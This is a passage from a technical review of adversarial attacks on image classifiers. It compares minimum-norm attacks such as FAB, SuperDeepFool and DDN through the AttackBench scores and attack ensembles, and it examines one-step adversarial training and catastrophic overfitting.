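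A fixed-budget attack must also be rerun for every ε. To compare PGD with FAB, Croce and Hein ran PGD for 150 iterations from 100 starting points at each of five budgets, or 150,000 queries per image. FAB covered all five budgets with 100 runs of 100 iterations, or about 30,000 queries if the gradients for all classes count as one backward pass. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, PGD took 31,900 seconds and FAB 12,093. PGD used 5 times as many queries but took only 2.6 times as long, probably because each of FAB's backward passes computes ten gradients. Croce and Hein concede that PGD could save time by skipping images it already fooled at a smaller budget.

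### Scoring an attack

A success rate describes an attack at only one value of ε. The median distance covers the whole test set, but it stays the same however badly the attack does on the hardest half of the images. A mean distance that leaves out failures makes an attack look better when it fails on hard images.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, proposed a score that avoids these problems. They run a pool of attacks on the same images and keep the smallest distance that any attack finds for each image. The robustness curve for these best distances is the attack frontier, a name that Scionis and colleagues later gave it. Let ε₀ be the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero, and let A be the share of images that the network classifies correctly without any attack. The score is

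optimality index = (A · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (A · ε₀ − area under the frontier),

with both areas taken from 0 to ε₀. An attack that matches the frontier everywhere scores 1, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0.

Suppose two attacks find these distances for four images, all of which the network classifies correctly at first:

| Image | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
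| First | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Fourth | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The frontier reaches zero at ε₀ = 0.8. When A is 1, the area under a curve is the average distance, with distances above ε₀ counted as ε₀. The areas are 0.5 for attack 1, 0.525 for attack 2 and 0.475 for the frontier. Subtracting each from 0.8 gives 0.3, 0.275 and 0.325, so attack 1 scores 0.3/0.325, or 92.3%, and attack 2 scores 0.275/0.325, or 84.6%.

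A single unusual image can change this result. If we add a fifth image for which both attacks find a distance of 4, ε₀ becomes 4, attack 1 scores 97.9% and attack 2 scores 98.6%. Both scores rise because the scale is longer, and the order reverses because attack 1's distance of 1.0 on the fourth image no longer counts as 0.8.

Small differences in the index can also correspond to sizeable differences in distance. If the frontier's average distance is a quarter of ε₀, an index of 97% means the attack's average perturbation is 9% longer than the frontier's.

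Nobody knows the true minimum distances for large networks, so the frontier's accuracy depends on the attacks in the pool. If they all miss the nearest boundary point, as gradient-following attacks do in the one-number ReLU network, each can still receive an index of 100%. For small networks, exact methods can find the true minimum distances. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used an exact method to show that adversarial retraining increases the distortion an attacker needs.

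### FAB against earlier attacks

Croce and Hein tested FAB on nine networks, three for each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. One network in each group had ordinary training, one had adversarial training against infinity-norm attacks, and one had adversarial training against 2-norm attacks. The table gives the average 2-norm of the perturbations, counting only the images on which each attack succeeded:

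| Network | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, infinity-norm training | 4.95 | 1.76 | 1.12 |
| MNIST, 2-norm training | 3.10 | 2.35 | 2.24 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, infinity-norm training | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, 2-norm training | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

DeepFool's perturbations are about 30% longer than FAB's on all three CIFAR-10 networks. The Carlini-Wagner attack's perturbations are within 1% to 5% of the length of FAB's on every network except the MNIST network with infinity-norm training, where they are 57% longer.

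That network would have looked robust if Croce and Hein had tested only DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and PGD. With a 2-norm budget of 2, its accuracy was 91.6% under DeepFool, 64.4% under Carlini-Wagner and 57.8% under PGD with 100 starts, but 0.2% under FAB with 100 starts. They attribute the failures of the first three attacks to gradient masking.

Over five budgets on each of the six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, average accuracy under 2-norm attacks was 35.6% for FAB, 44.9% for PGD and 56.1% for DeepFool, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Without the MNIST network just described, FAB's lead over PGD shrinks from 9.4 points to 3.4. The infinity-norm results were much closer, at 45.5% for FAB and 46.1% for PGD. On Restricted ImageNet, PGD was about one point stronger than FAB in the infinity-norm and 1.5 points stronger in the 2-norm, while FAB was 2.5 points stronger in the 1-norm.

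FAB clearly outperformed PGD on one CIFAR-10 network trained with a special loss. PGD on the cross-entropy left the network's accuracy at 90.2%. After Croce and Hein divided the network's scores by a million, PGD reduced accuracy to 12.9% with steps of ε/10 and to 2.5% with steps of ε/2. FAB, which is unaffected by the scale of the scores, reduced accuracy to 0.3% without rescaling.

### SuperDeepFool against later attacks

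By 2023 the comparison included DDN, FMN and ALMA. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report the median 2-norm and the number of gradient computations per image:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26, 14 | 0.31, 23 | 1.36, 34 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09, 25 | 0.09, 37 | 0.80, 49 |
| ALMA | 0.10, 100 | 0.10, 100 | 0.85, 100 |
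| FAB | 0.11, 100 | 0.10, 900 | 0.81, 900 |
| FMN | 0.11, 100 | 0.10, 1,000 | 0.82, 1,000 |
| DDN | 0.13, 100 | 0.17, 1,000 | 1.10, 1,000 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.12, 90,000 | 0.21, 82,667 | 1.17, 52,000 |

SuperDeepFool finds the smallest perturbations in every column, although its lead over the next attack is about the size of the rounding error. Its main advantage is speed. On the CIFAR-10 network, it took 0.48 seconds, compared with 1.42 for FMN and 735 for Carlini-Wagner. On ordinary networks, it is roughly three times as accurate as DeepFool while computing less than twice as many gradients.

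The result was different on a digit classifier trained to be verifiably robust, where more computation did produce a shorter perturbation. SuperDeepFool fooled the classifier on every image with a median perturbation of 1.37, using 52 gradients. ALMA also fooled it on every image, and its median was 8% smaller, at 1.26, but it used 1,000 gradients. With only 100, its median was four times as large. FMN failed on 11% of the images even with 1,000 gradients, FAB's median was 3.34, and Carlini-Wagner succeeded on fewer than 5% of the images.

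The gradient counts leave out forward passes, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues do not seem to count FAB's gradients consistently. They allowed each attack 100 or 1,000 iterations and reported the better result, but FAB's count is 10,000 on MNIST, or ten per iteration, and only 100 on CIFAR-10. DeepFool's median perturbation on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network is 0.26 in this comparison but 0.19 on the same type of network in their line-search experiment, and they do not explain the difference.

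They also replaced AutoAttack's targeted Auto-PGD runs, which they had found to be the slowest part, with SuperDeepFool. On six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with a 2-norm budget of 0.5, this cut the average number of gradients from 721–1,469 to 432–715, depending on the network. Measured accuracy fell by up to 4.2 points on four networks, stayed the same on one and rose by 0.8 points on another. A faster minimum-norm attack can thus replace the slower fixed-budget runs on most of these networks, but on the last one it made the evaluation weaker.

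### AttackBench

The designers of an attack usually choose the competitors, settings and networks for its first comparison. AttackBench was an attempt to test attacks under the same conditions. Cinà, Rony and colleagues collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six software libraries and from the original code. They ran them on five CIFAR-10 networks, using all 10,000 test images, and on four ImageNet networks, using 5,000 images. Two of the nine networks had no defence, and one relied on obfuscated gradients. On ImageNet they left out implementations that had done poorly on CIFAR-10.

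Their program counts the queries to each network and stops an attack after 2,000. It keeps the best perturbation found by then, even if the attack itself would return a later, worse one. For fixed-budget attacks, it searches over ε. All attacks use their default settings, except that the Carlini-Wagner attack must fit its search for the weight c into the 2,000 queries, a small fraction of the number it normally uses.

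The leading attacks and their average optimality indices were:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0-norm | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| 1-norm | PDPGD, 93.2% | Auto-PGD, 98.0% |
| 2-norm | DDN, 92.9% | DDN, at least 98.1% |
| Infinity-norm | Targeted Auto-PGD, 97.6% | Targeted Auto-PGD, 99.2% |

Auto-PGD was designed for a fixed perturbation budget, but it matched DDN to one decimal place in the 2-norm on CIFAR-10. In a 2025 summary of the campaign, Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and Auto-PGD consistently did best. Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient, so its size does not affect the step length, and the best ones all change their step size during the run.

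DeepFool was among the five worst attacks on CIFAR-10. In the 2-norm, the Foolbox library's version scored 40.6% and the ART library's version scored 32.3%. In the infinity-norm, Foolbox's version scored 46.8%, the second-lowest score. The fast gradient sign method, which computes one direction, scored 62.9% in that norm when a search chose the best perturbation length for each image. This reverses the order of the two attacks in the 2015 experiments, which did not fit ε to each image.

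The score of 40.6% is surprisingly low given the FAB comparison, where DeepFool's perturbations were only about 30% too long. If the frontier's average distance were a quarter of ε₀, perturbations 30% too long would score about 90%, and a score of 40.6% would mean perturbations nearly three times as long as necessary. Part of the gap may come from the software, and part from the networks, because the index averages over five of them and DeepFool could do very badly on the one with obfuscated gradients. Foolbox's 2-norm version of DeepFool also used 256 forward and 255 backward passes per image in this test, possibly because it attacks images in batches and continues until the last one in the batch changes class.

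FAB is not among the five best attacks for any norm or the five worst on CIFAR-10, so it ranked in between. Inefficient software probably also hurt its ranking. Cinà, Rony and colleagues found versions of FAB and Carlini-Wagner that compute the gradients of two scores separately and subtract them, although one backward pass through the difference of the scores would give the same result.

Some fast attacks lose accuracy on larger networks. VFGA, a 0-norm attack that stops early, used 388 forward and 18 backward passes on CIFAR-10, where σ-zero used 999 of each. VFGA succeeded on 94.4% of the CIFAR-10 images, with an index of 80.2%. On ImageNet its success rate fell to 63.6% and its index to 71.2%. PDPGD was both fast and accurate in the 1-norm on ImageNet, where it reached an index of 97.3% in a third of the time that Auto-PGD took to reach 98.0%.

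The choice of library sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. In the 1-norm on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% with its original code and 26% with ART. ART starts each run from five random points instead of one, so the attack used up its queries before the search could reach small perturbation budgets. On ImageNet, the original code scored only 36.2% in the 2-norm and 39.1% in the infinity-norm, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 95.9% and 97%. The original used the cross-entropy loss by default, and AdvLib used the ratio loss. The name "Auto-PGD" alone therefore doesn't identify which attack a robustness evaluation used. Some implementations also had bugs, such as a version of DeepFool that crashes on certain class labels.

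These rankings hold for 2,000 queries and default settings, and they conflict with some earlier results. DDN led the 2-norm ranking on ImageNet, but in the comparison by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, its median perturbation on an ordinary ImageNet network was almost twice as large as SuperDeepFool's. AttackBench is not neutral, because its authors include designers of σ-zero, DDN, FMN and ALMA. However, its code is public, and it applies the same rules to every attack.

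### Ensembles of attacks

No attack in AttackBench reached 100%, so different attacks find the shortest perturbation on different images. Scionis and colleagues therefore asked how to divide a fixed number of queries among several attacks. They used 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. They chose the ensembles on 17 of these and held out the other 13 for testing, with 1,000 images per network and norm.

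The pool contains PDPGD and its plain gradient version PDGD, FMN, ALMA, DDN, σ-zero and minimum-norm Auto-PGD. It does not contain DeepFool, FAB or any black-box attack. Each attack ran once in its ordinary form, nine times targeting different wrong classes and, if it allows them, five times from random starts. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries.

A greedy method builds the ensembles, starting with no queries. At each step, it compares possible increases to the query allowance of any one run, in multiples of 100, and chooses the one that adds most to the average optimality index per extra query. It stops when it reaches the total query limit. Scionis and colleagues saved the ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each ensemble contains the smaller ones, so a user can begin with 4,000 queries and later extend to a larger ensemble without starting over.

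The best individual attack is not necessarily useful in an ensemble. DDN ranked first for the 2-norm in AttackBench but received no queries at any level. The 2-norm ensemble consists of ALMA, PDGD and two versions of minimum-norm Auto-PGD, and uses most of its queries for restarts and targeted runs. For the 1-norm, FMN's ordinary run received only 100 queries because a longer run found little that the other attacks had missed.

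The table shows the average index over the 13 held-out networks. Each number in brackets is the number of networks on which the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack.

| Norm | AutoAttack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 97.8% | 97.8% (8) | 98.6% (12) | 98.9% (13) |
| 2-norm | 97.1% | 98.8% (12) | 99.4% (12) | 99.6% (12) |
| Infinity-norm | 99.2% | 99.3% (9) | 99.5% (10) | 99.6% (10) |

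The gains are largest in the 2-norm and small in the infinity-norm, which researchers most often use when designing attacks and training defences. In the 0-norm, which AutoAttack does not cover, the largest ensemble scored between 98.1% and 99.8% on the held-out networks.

AutoAttack compares more favourably at a single budget, which is how researchers normally use it. With 12,000 queries, the ensembles reduced accuracy at least as far as AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 networks in the 1-norm, all 13 in the 2-norm and 5 in the infinity-norm. The largest difference in the ensembles' favour was on an ImageNet network with a 2-norm budget of 3, where AutoAttack left 20.3% accuracy and the ensemble 15.5%. In the infinity-norm, AutoAttack reduced accuracy by 0.2 points more on average, and it needed about 5,100 queries per image. Those queries measure accuracy at one budget, however, while an ensemble's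 12,000 give the whole robustness curve.

Some features of the comparison favour the ensembles. The frontier includes only distances found by the pool from which the ensembles come, so a shorter perturbation found by AutoAttack would not lower it. The straight lines between AutoAttack's ten measured points also lie above the real curve wherever it is convex, which makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. Since several of the differences are only a few tenths of a point, this could decide which method does better on some networks.

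The held-out networks are also less independent than the term suggests, because at least six of them come from the same papers as networks in the first group and use the same dataset. This may partly explain why the ensembles' scores on the two groups differ by less than 0.4 points. Scionis and colleagues point out that their pool cannot fairly test defences that obfuscate gradients, because every attack in it uses gradients. They add that running the whole pool in advance takes a lot of computation, which the figure of 12,000 queries does not include.

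They then used the largest ensemble to rank the defences. The greatest distance that any network achieved on each image defines a defence frontier, and each network's score is the area under its curve divided by the area under this frontier. The ranking depends heavily on the norm. A CIFAR-10 network with infinity-norm training ranked first of 20 in that norm, with a score of 87.7%, but 14th in the 1-norm and 16th in the 2-norm. Rankings based on a single budget were also unstable. In AutoAttack's ranking, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places as the 2-norm budget varied.

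An evaluation with few queries is sometimes enough to reject a new defence, because more queries can only lower a network's measured curve. If the new network's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established network's curve after 12,000, the remaining 8,000 queries cannot reverse the order. This holds for the ensemble, but a stronger attack from outside the pool could still lower the established network's curve further than the new one's.

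### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

The 30 networks in the ensemble study are all defended, and the main AttackBench scores average over ordinary and defended networks. The gap between DeepFool and stronger attacks on each type of network is therefore easiest to see in the papers on FAB and SuperDeepFool. The table gives the length of DeepFool's perturbations divided by the length of FAB's or SuperDeepFool's:

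| Comparison | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| FAB, MNIST, 2-norm | 1.1 | 4.4 and 1.4 |
| FAB, MNIST, infinity-norm | 1.2 | 1.6 and 1.5 |
| FAB, CIFAR-10, 2-norm | 1.3 | 1.3 and 1.3 |
| SuperDeepFool, CIFAR-10, 2-norm | 1.9 | 1.3, 1.9 and 1.2 |
| SuperDeepFool, ImageNet, 2-norm | 3.4 | 1.7 |

After adversarial training, the gap is larger on MNIST, especially on the network with masked gradients, half as large on ImageNet, and the same or smaller on CIFAR-10. Depth may explain why the two CIFAR-10 rows differ for ordinary training, since the network in the FAB comparison has ten layers with weights and the one in the SuperDeepFool comparison has 28.

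The absolute gap can also be large when the relative gap is small. On the ImageNet networks, DeepFool's median exceeds SuperDeepFool's by 0.22 after ordinary training and by 0.56 after adversarial training. These figures all compare upper bounds. If FAB and SuperDeepFool also miss the nearest boundary point more often on defended networks, the true gap there is larger than the table shows.

Linear steps can be expected to work better after adversarial training because it lowers curvature. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the largest curvature at each image relative to the length of the gradient. The average was 74 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 4.3 for one trained on DDN's examples and 1.7 for one trained on SuperDeepFool's. But adversarial training also moves the boundary further from the images, so the linear approximation has to stay accurate over a longer distance. The median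 distance was 0.09 for the ordinary network, 0.73 for the DDN-trained one and 1.01 for the SuperDeepFool-trained one. Multiplying curvature by distance gives a rough version of the ratio M·g(x)/N² from the section on the error of one step. The result is about 6.7 for the ordinary network, 3.2 for the DDN-trained one and 1.7 for the SuperDeepFool-trained one. Adversarial training reduces the ratio, but all three values are far above 0.5, the point beyond which the curvature bound gives no upper limit on the distance.

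## When one linear step is enough

Adversarial training trains a network on perturbed images and computes a new perturbation for every image in every pass through the data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 30 passes require 1.5 million perturbations. At two queries each, single linear steps take 3 million queries. Ten steps of PGD per image would take 30 million, and a 1,000-query attack would take 1.5 billion. Searches that score thousands of candidate inputs and studies that compare many networks also require computing many distances. The linear step's error is acceptable in some of these uses, but others increase it.

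### One-step training as a gradient penalty

Let L(x) be the training loss at an image x, and let G be the q-norm of its gradient with respect to the image. By Hölder's inequality, a perturbation of p-norm ε can raise the linear approximation of the loss by at most εG, and a dual step r of length ε achieves this. A network that trains on the perturbed image therefore minimises

L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + εG.

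Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the losses on the original and the perturbed image, which halves the extra term:

½L(x) + ½L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + (ε/2)G.

To first order, training on one-step adversarial examples is the same as adding a penalty of ε/2 times the dual norm of the loss gradient. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel et al., 2019) proves this for any norm. For infinity-norm perturbations, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. For 2-norm perturbations, it is the gradient's Euclidean length, which Drucker and LeCun penalised in 1991 to improve generalisation.

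Both methods also update the weights in the same way. Let v be the dual step scaled to p-norm 1, so that G is the inner product of v and the loss gradient. Since v maximises this product, a small change in v leaves it the same to first order, and we can treat v as constant when differentiating G with respect to the weights. A training program does this when it computes the perturbation and then holds it fixed during the update. Penalising G directly would require a second backward pass through the gradient computation.

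Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the equivalence on small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. Networks trained with a gradient penalty and networks trained on one-step adversarial examples of the corresponding size had almost the same gradient norms, accuracy and vulnerability to PGD. Training on seven-step PGD examples gave no better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. But the test attacks changed each pixel value by at most 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255. Linear approximations are most accurate for small changes.

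Roth and colleagues extend the equivalence to iterative attacks. The attacker tries to move the network's scores as far as possible from those of the original image, and training keeps the two sets of scores close. If the perturbed images stay within one linear region, the scores are a linear function of the perturbation, and PGD with a very large step size becomes the power method. This method uses repeated matrix multiplication to find the direction a matrix stretches most. Training on these examples therefore penalises the greatest stretch, called the operator norm. The proof assumes a single linear region, so it offers little support for the equivalence at budgets large enough to cross many regions.

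### Putting the distance estimate in the loss

Large-margin training uses the first-order estimate itself as the training objective. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, set a target distance γ and penalise every rival class whose linearised boundary is closer than that:

loss = max(0, γ − gap / N),

where the gap is the score of the correct class minus the rival's score, and N is the q-norm of the gap's gradient. For a misclassified image the gap is negative, so the penalty exceeds γ. The same formula works at a hidden layer, with the layer's outputs in place of the pixel values.

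In the worked example with a margin of 1 and a 2-norm N of 5, the distance is 0.2, so a target of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.3. Doubling all the scores doubles the margin and N, so the distance and the loss stay the same. By contrast, a network can lower its cross-entropy on correctly classified images just by making all its scores larger.

A linear classifier can reduce the large-margin loss only by moving its boundary away from the image, but a neural network can also reduce it by flattening the margin there without moving the boundary. For the margin 1 − 0.01t − 5t² from the section on the error of one step, the estimate is 100 and the real distance is 0.446, so a target of 0.5 would wrongly count as met. Treating N as a constant when computing the weight update removes the reward for a flatter gradient, because the update then only increases the score gap. It also avoids the second backward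 pass, but the estimate can still be wrong.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on one-step examples has a similar weakness, and it causes failures at ordinary budgets. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against infinity-norm perturbations of 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts:

| Training attack | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
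|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero partway through training, while the network still resists the one-step attack. Early stopping preserves some of the robustness but lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

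When one-step training works, it produces real robustness. Wong and colleagues trained small MNIST networks with either one-step or PGD examples, then used an exact solver to find the share of images whose classification no infinity-norm perturbation of up to 0.1 could change. The share was 96.8% for one-step training and 96.7% for PGD training.

### Lost local linearity

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked one such failure on CIFAR-10 in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around the 23rd epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

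They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the loss gradient at an image and at a random point within ε of it. If the loss is linear over the whole ε-ball, the alignment is 1 and the one-step attack is optimal. The alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass, so the gradient at the image no longer gave useful information about the rest of the ball.

The second-order term of the loss suggests how training can lead there. For a smooth loss with second-derivative matrix H,

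L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + εG + ½ r·Hr.

Training against a one-step attack is equivalent to penalizing the gradient norm only when the higher-order terms of the loss are negligible. Training can lower the loss under attack by shrinking the gradient, as intended, but it can also make those terms strongly negative and leave the gradient large. The loss then rises along the attack direction and falls again before the step ends. Suppose the margin along the step is 1 − 6t + 6t², where t = 1 is the full step. The one-step attack ends at a margin of 1 and fails, although the margin halfway along is −0.5. PGD takes shorter steps, so it finds the misclassified images in between.

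Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the failure in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, so it does not require a deep network. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies small noise. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the failure in deeper networks.

### Random starts and shorter steps

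Wong and colleagues thought random starts worked because they produced more varied examples. A step of ε from the original image always ends at a corner of the permitted cube, whereas a random start can also lead to points inside it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD examples pushed to the corners. The networks kept 50.64% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so examples inside the cube are not necessary for robustness.

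A random start also makes the perturbation shorter, because part of the step often cancels the starting noise. If a is the step size divided by ε, the typical 2-norm of the result, as a share of the 2-norm at a corner, is

√(1/3 + a²/2 − a³/6).

With a = 1.25, the recommended value, this is 0.89, which matches the length of a plain step of about 7/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore trained with a plain step of 7/255 and no randomness. With early stopping, this reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for a plain step of 8/255. With a = 2, the formula gives 1, because a step of 2ε reaches a corner from any starting point. This explains why the step of 16/255 in the table above failed despite its random start.

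Shorter perturbations let one-step training work at larger budgets, but they do not remove the cause of its failure. On CIFAR-10, the random start raised the largest budget at which one-step training works from 6/255 to 9/255, but robustness vanished again at 10/255. At 16/255, early stopping preserved 22.24% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.65% for training with ten PGD steps.

### Gradient alignment as a penalty

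Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss equal to one minus the cosine between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point nearby. The penalty depends only on the directions of the gradients, so shrinking them does not reduce it. With GradAlign, one-step training did not collapse at any budget they tried, including 32/255.

The penalty requires a backward pass through a gradient, which makes training about three times slower. The penalty may also be unnecessary at small budgets. On ImageNet, plain one-step training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, the version with a random start collapsed after three epochs, while the plain version did not. This is the opposite of the CIFAR-10 result, but ImageNet training took too much compute to repeat with several random seeds.

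### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained more than twenty methods on the same network with the same settings, three times each. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with the standard deviation over the three runs:

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 37.3 ± 0.3% | 33 |
| One step, random start | 43.1 ± 5.3% | 32 |
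| GradAlign | 48.0 ± 0.6% | 94 |
| LIET | 50.0 ± 0.2% | 43 |
| PGD | 44.3 ± 0.1% | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 117 |

LIET is a one-step method that removes information about the label from the training process. For every method, Pan and Yao kept the version of the network that did best against PGD on held-out images, which is why the plain one-step result is not zero. They conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. This is clearly true for plain PGD. Compared with PGD with weight averaging, which replaces the final weights with a running average, LIET is half a point behind on CIFAR-10 and a tenth of a point ahead on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small ImageNet pictures. It takes less than half as long on both datasets.

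GradAlign no longer looks attractive, because on Tiny-ImageNet it took ten hours, compared with about eight for PGD, and was less robust than PGD with weight averaging. Reliability also varies between methods. ELLE, which encourages local linearity in a different way, had a standard deviation of 25 points on CIFAR-10, probably because some of its runs collapsed.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, asks why training does not undo the failure. Pan saved the weights of a plain one-step training run every 100 batches, together with their running average. Between two saves, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along this line, the training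 loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, but accuracy under PGD fell by about three quarters. Gradient descent on the training loss is therefore hardly pushed back toward the robust weights.

Measurements every 50 batches support the linearity explanation. The cosine between the one-step direction and the PGD direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and accuracy under PGD collapsed only after that. Measurements once per pass are too infrequent to detect this warning.

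Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. When Pan added this rule to a strong one-step method that had collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs, all four runs kept their robustness. They averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack, almost the same as PGD with weight averaging, though the rule was needed in only one run. The rule cannot prevent the collapse of plain one-step training, the method on which the drift was measured, because the average eventually deteriorates too. Pan also notes that four successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%, and that in one collapsed run accuracy under PGD stayed high on the held-out images. Pan is an author of both the benchmark and LIET, so independent tests would be useful.

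*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the failure to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern, here the one-step perturbation. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the collapsed network has forgotten nearly all the features it used for more than one class. Both accounts are compatible with lost linearity, because they concern what the network learns, while gradient alignment concerns the shape of the loss.

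*SORA* (2026) lists several newer remedies that adjust the size of the attack step during training, for example according to how well the starting noise aligns with the gradient. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) replaces the infinity-norm step with one for another p-norm and uses no random noise. For finite p, the dual step changes pixel values with small gradients by less than ε, so this remedy probably also works partly by shortening the perturbation.

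According to *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), one-step training is more stable when it starts from a pretrained network. Training from scratch can fail at 7/255. With a pretrained network, collapse became a problem at 16/255, where accuracy under attack was 10 points lower than with PGD. Training only the last layer did not cause collapse at any budget. This fits the linearity account, because the frozen layers cannot become less linear.

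### Hedging models

He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, use the dual step in finance. They train networks to hedge options on simulated price paths, and perturb the paths to make the losses worse. Their budget δ limits the average perturbation over all paths, so Hölder's inequality applies twice. Within a path, every price moves by the same amount in the direction of the gradient's sign. Across paths, those with larger gradients receive more of the budget. With two paths whose gradients have 1-norms of 1 and 3, and a budget on the root mean square, the moves are 0.45δ and 1.34δ. The formula becomes exact only as δ shrinks to zero, so He and colleagues also repeat it in smaller steps. They report that hedging strategies trained this way did better than ordinary ones on new data. (Their general formula for the dual direction omits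 the division by N^(q−1), but this factor is 1 for the infinity-norm, which they use within each path.)

### Searching over discrete changes

In the Twitter study by Kulynych and colleagues, the A* search always continues from the candidate with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. For the linear detector, the closed-form distance never overestimates the remaining cost, because it assumes that an attacker can change features freely, whereas a real attacker has fewer options.

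An estimate that is far too low, however, is of little help to the search. Moving a feature into the next range changes two 0/1 entries, a change of size 2 in the 1-norm, about 1.41 in the 2-norm and 1 in the infinity-norm. The average estimates in these norms were 2.18, 0.52 and 0.059. Only the 1-norm estimate was at least as large as one move, and only it made the search consistently faster. The other two slightly reduced the number of candidates, but the search took as long as it did without an estimate.

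Kulynych and colleagues also multiplied the estimate by a constant, which makes the search rely on it more. With a constant of 5, the cost of the result is at most five times the minimum. The search ran about a thousand times faster, and every sequence it found for the basic attack still had the minimum cost. When the detector had to be 75% confident that the account was human, a few sequences had up to 1.2 times the minimum cost.

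The same theorem bounds the extra cost when the detector is non-linear and the first-order estimate can be too high. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost by more than 17%, as for the first example margin in the section on one-step error, the sequence costs at most 17% more than the cheapest one. On the non-linear detector tested, the estimate's error was harmless, but the search saved no time unless the constant was above 2. Computing a new gradient for every candidate cancelled the benefit of examining fewer candidates.

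### Ranking images and networks

One-step estimates can be useful for ranking even when the distances are wrong, as they were for Balda and colleagues' four networks, because a ranking depends only on order. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues provide evidence from many more networks. When they plotted the average norm of the loss gradient against the share of images that PGD could get the network to misclassify, networks trained with different methods lay almost on a single curve. All these networks had the same architecture, and the perturbation budget was the small one described above.

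Gradients also correctly predicted how image size affects vulnerability. For networks with random initial weights, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the 1-norm of the loss gradient grows with the square root of the number of pixel values. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to up to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a network for each size. The gradients grew as predicted and the networks became more vulnerable to PGD, but accuracy without an attack did not change. Strong adversarial training weakened the effect and eventually removed it.

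The estimate should be best at identifying the images closest to the boundary, because the relative error of a linear step gets smaller as the margin does. Even the margin alone, without division by the gradient norm, gives some indication of which images will lose their robustness first. In Pan's run, these tended to be the images with the smallest margins beforehand. Images lost their robustness in a similar order in a second, independently trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

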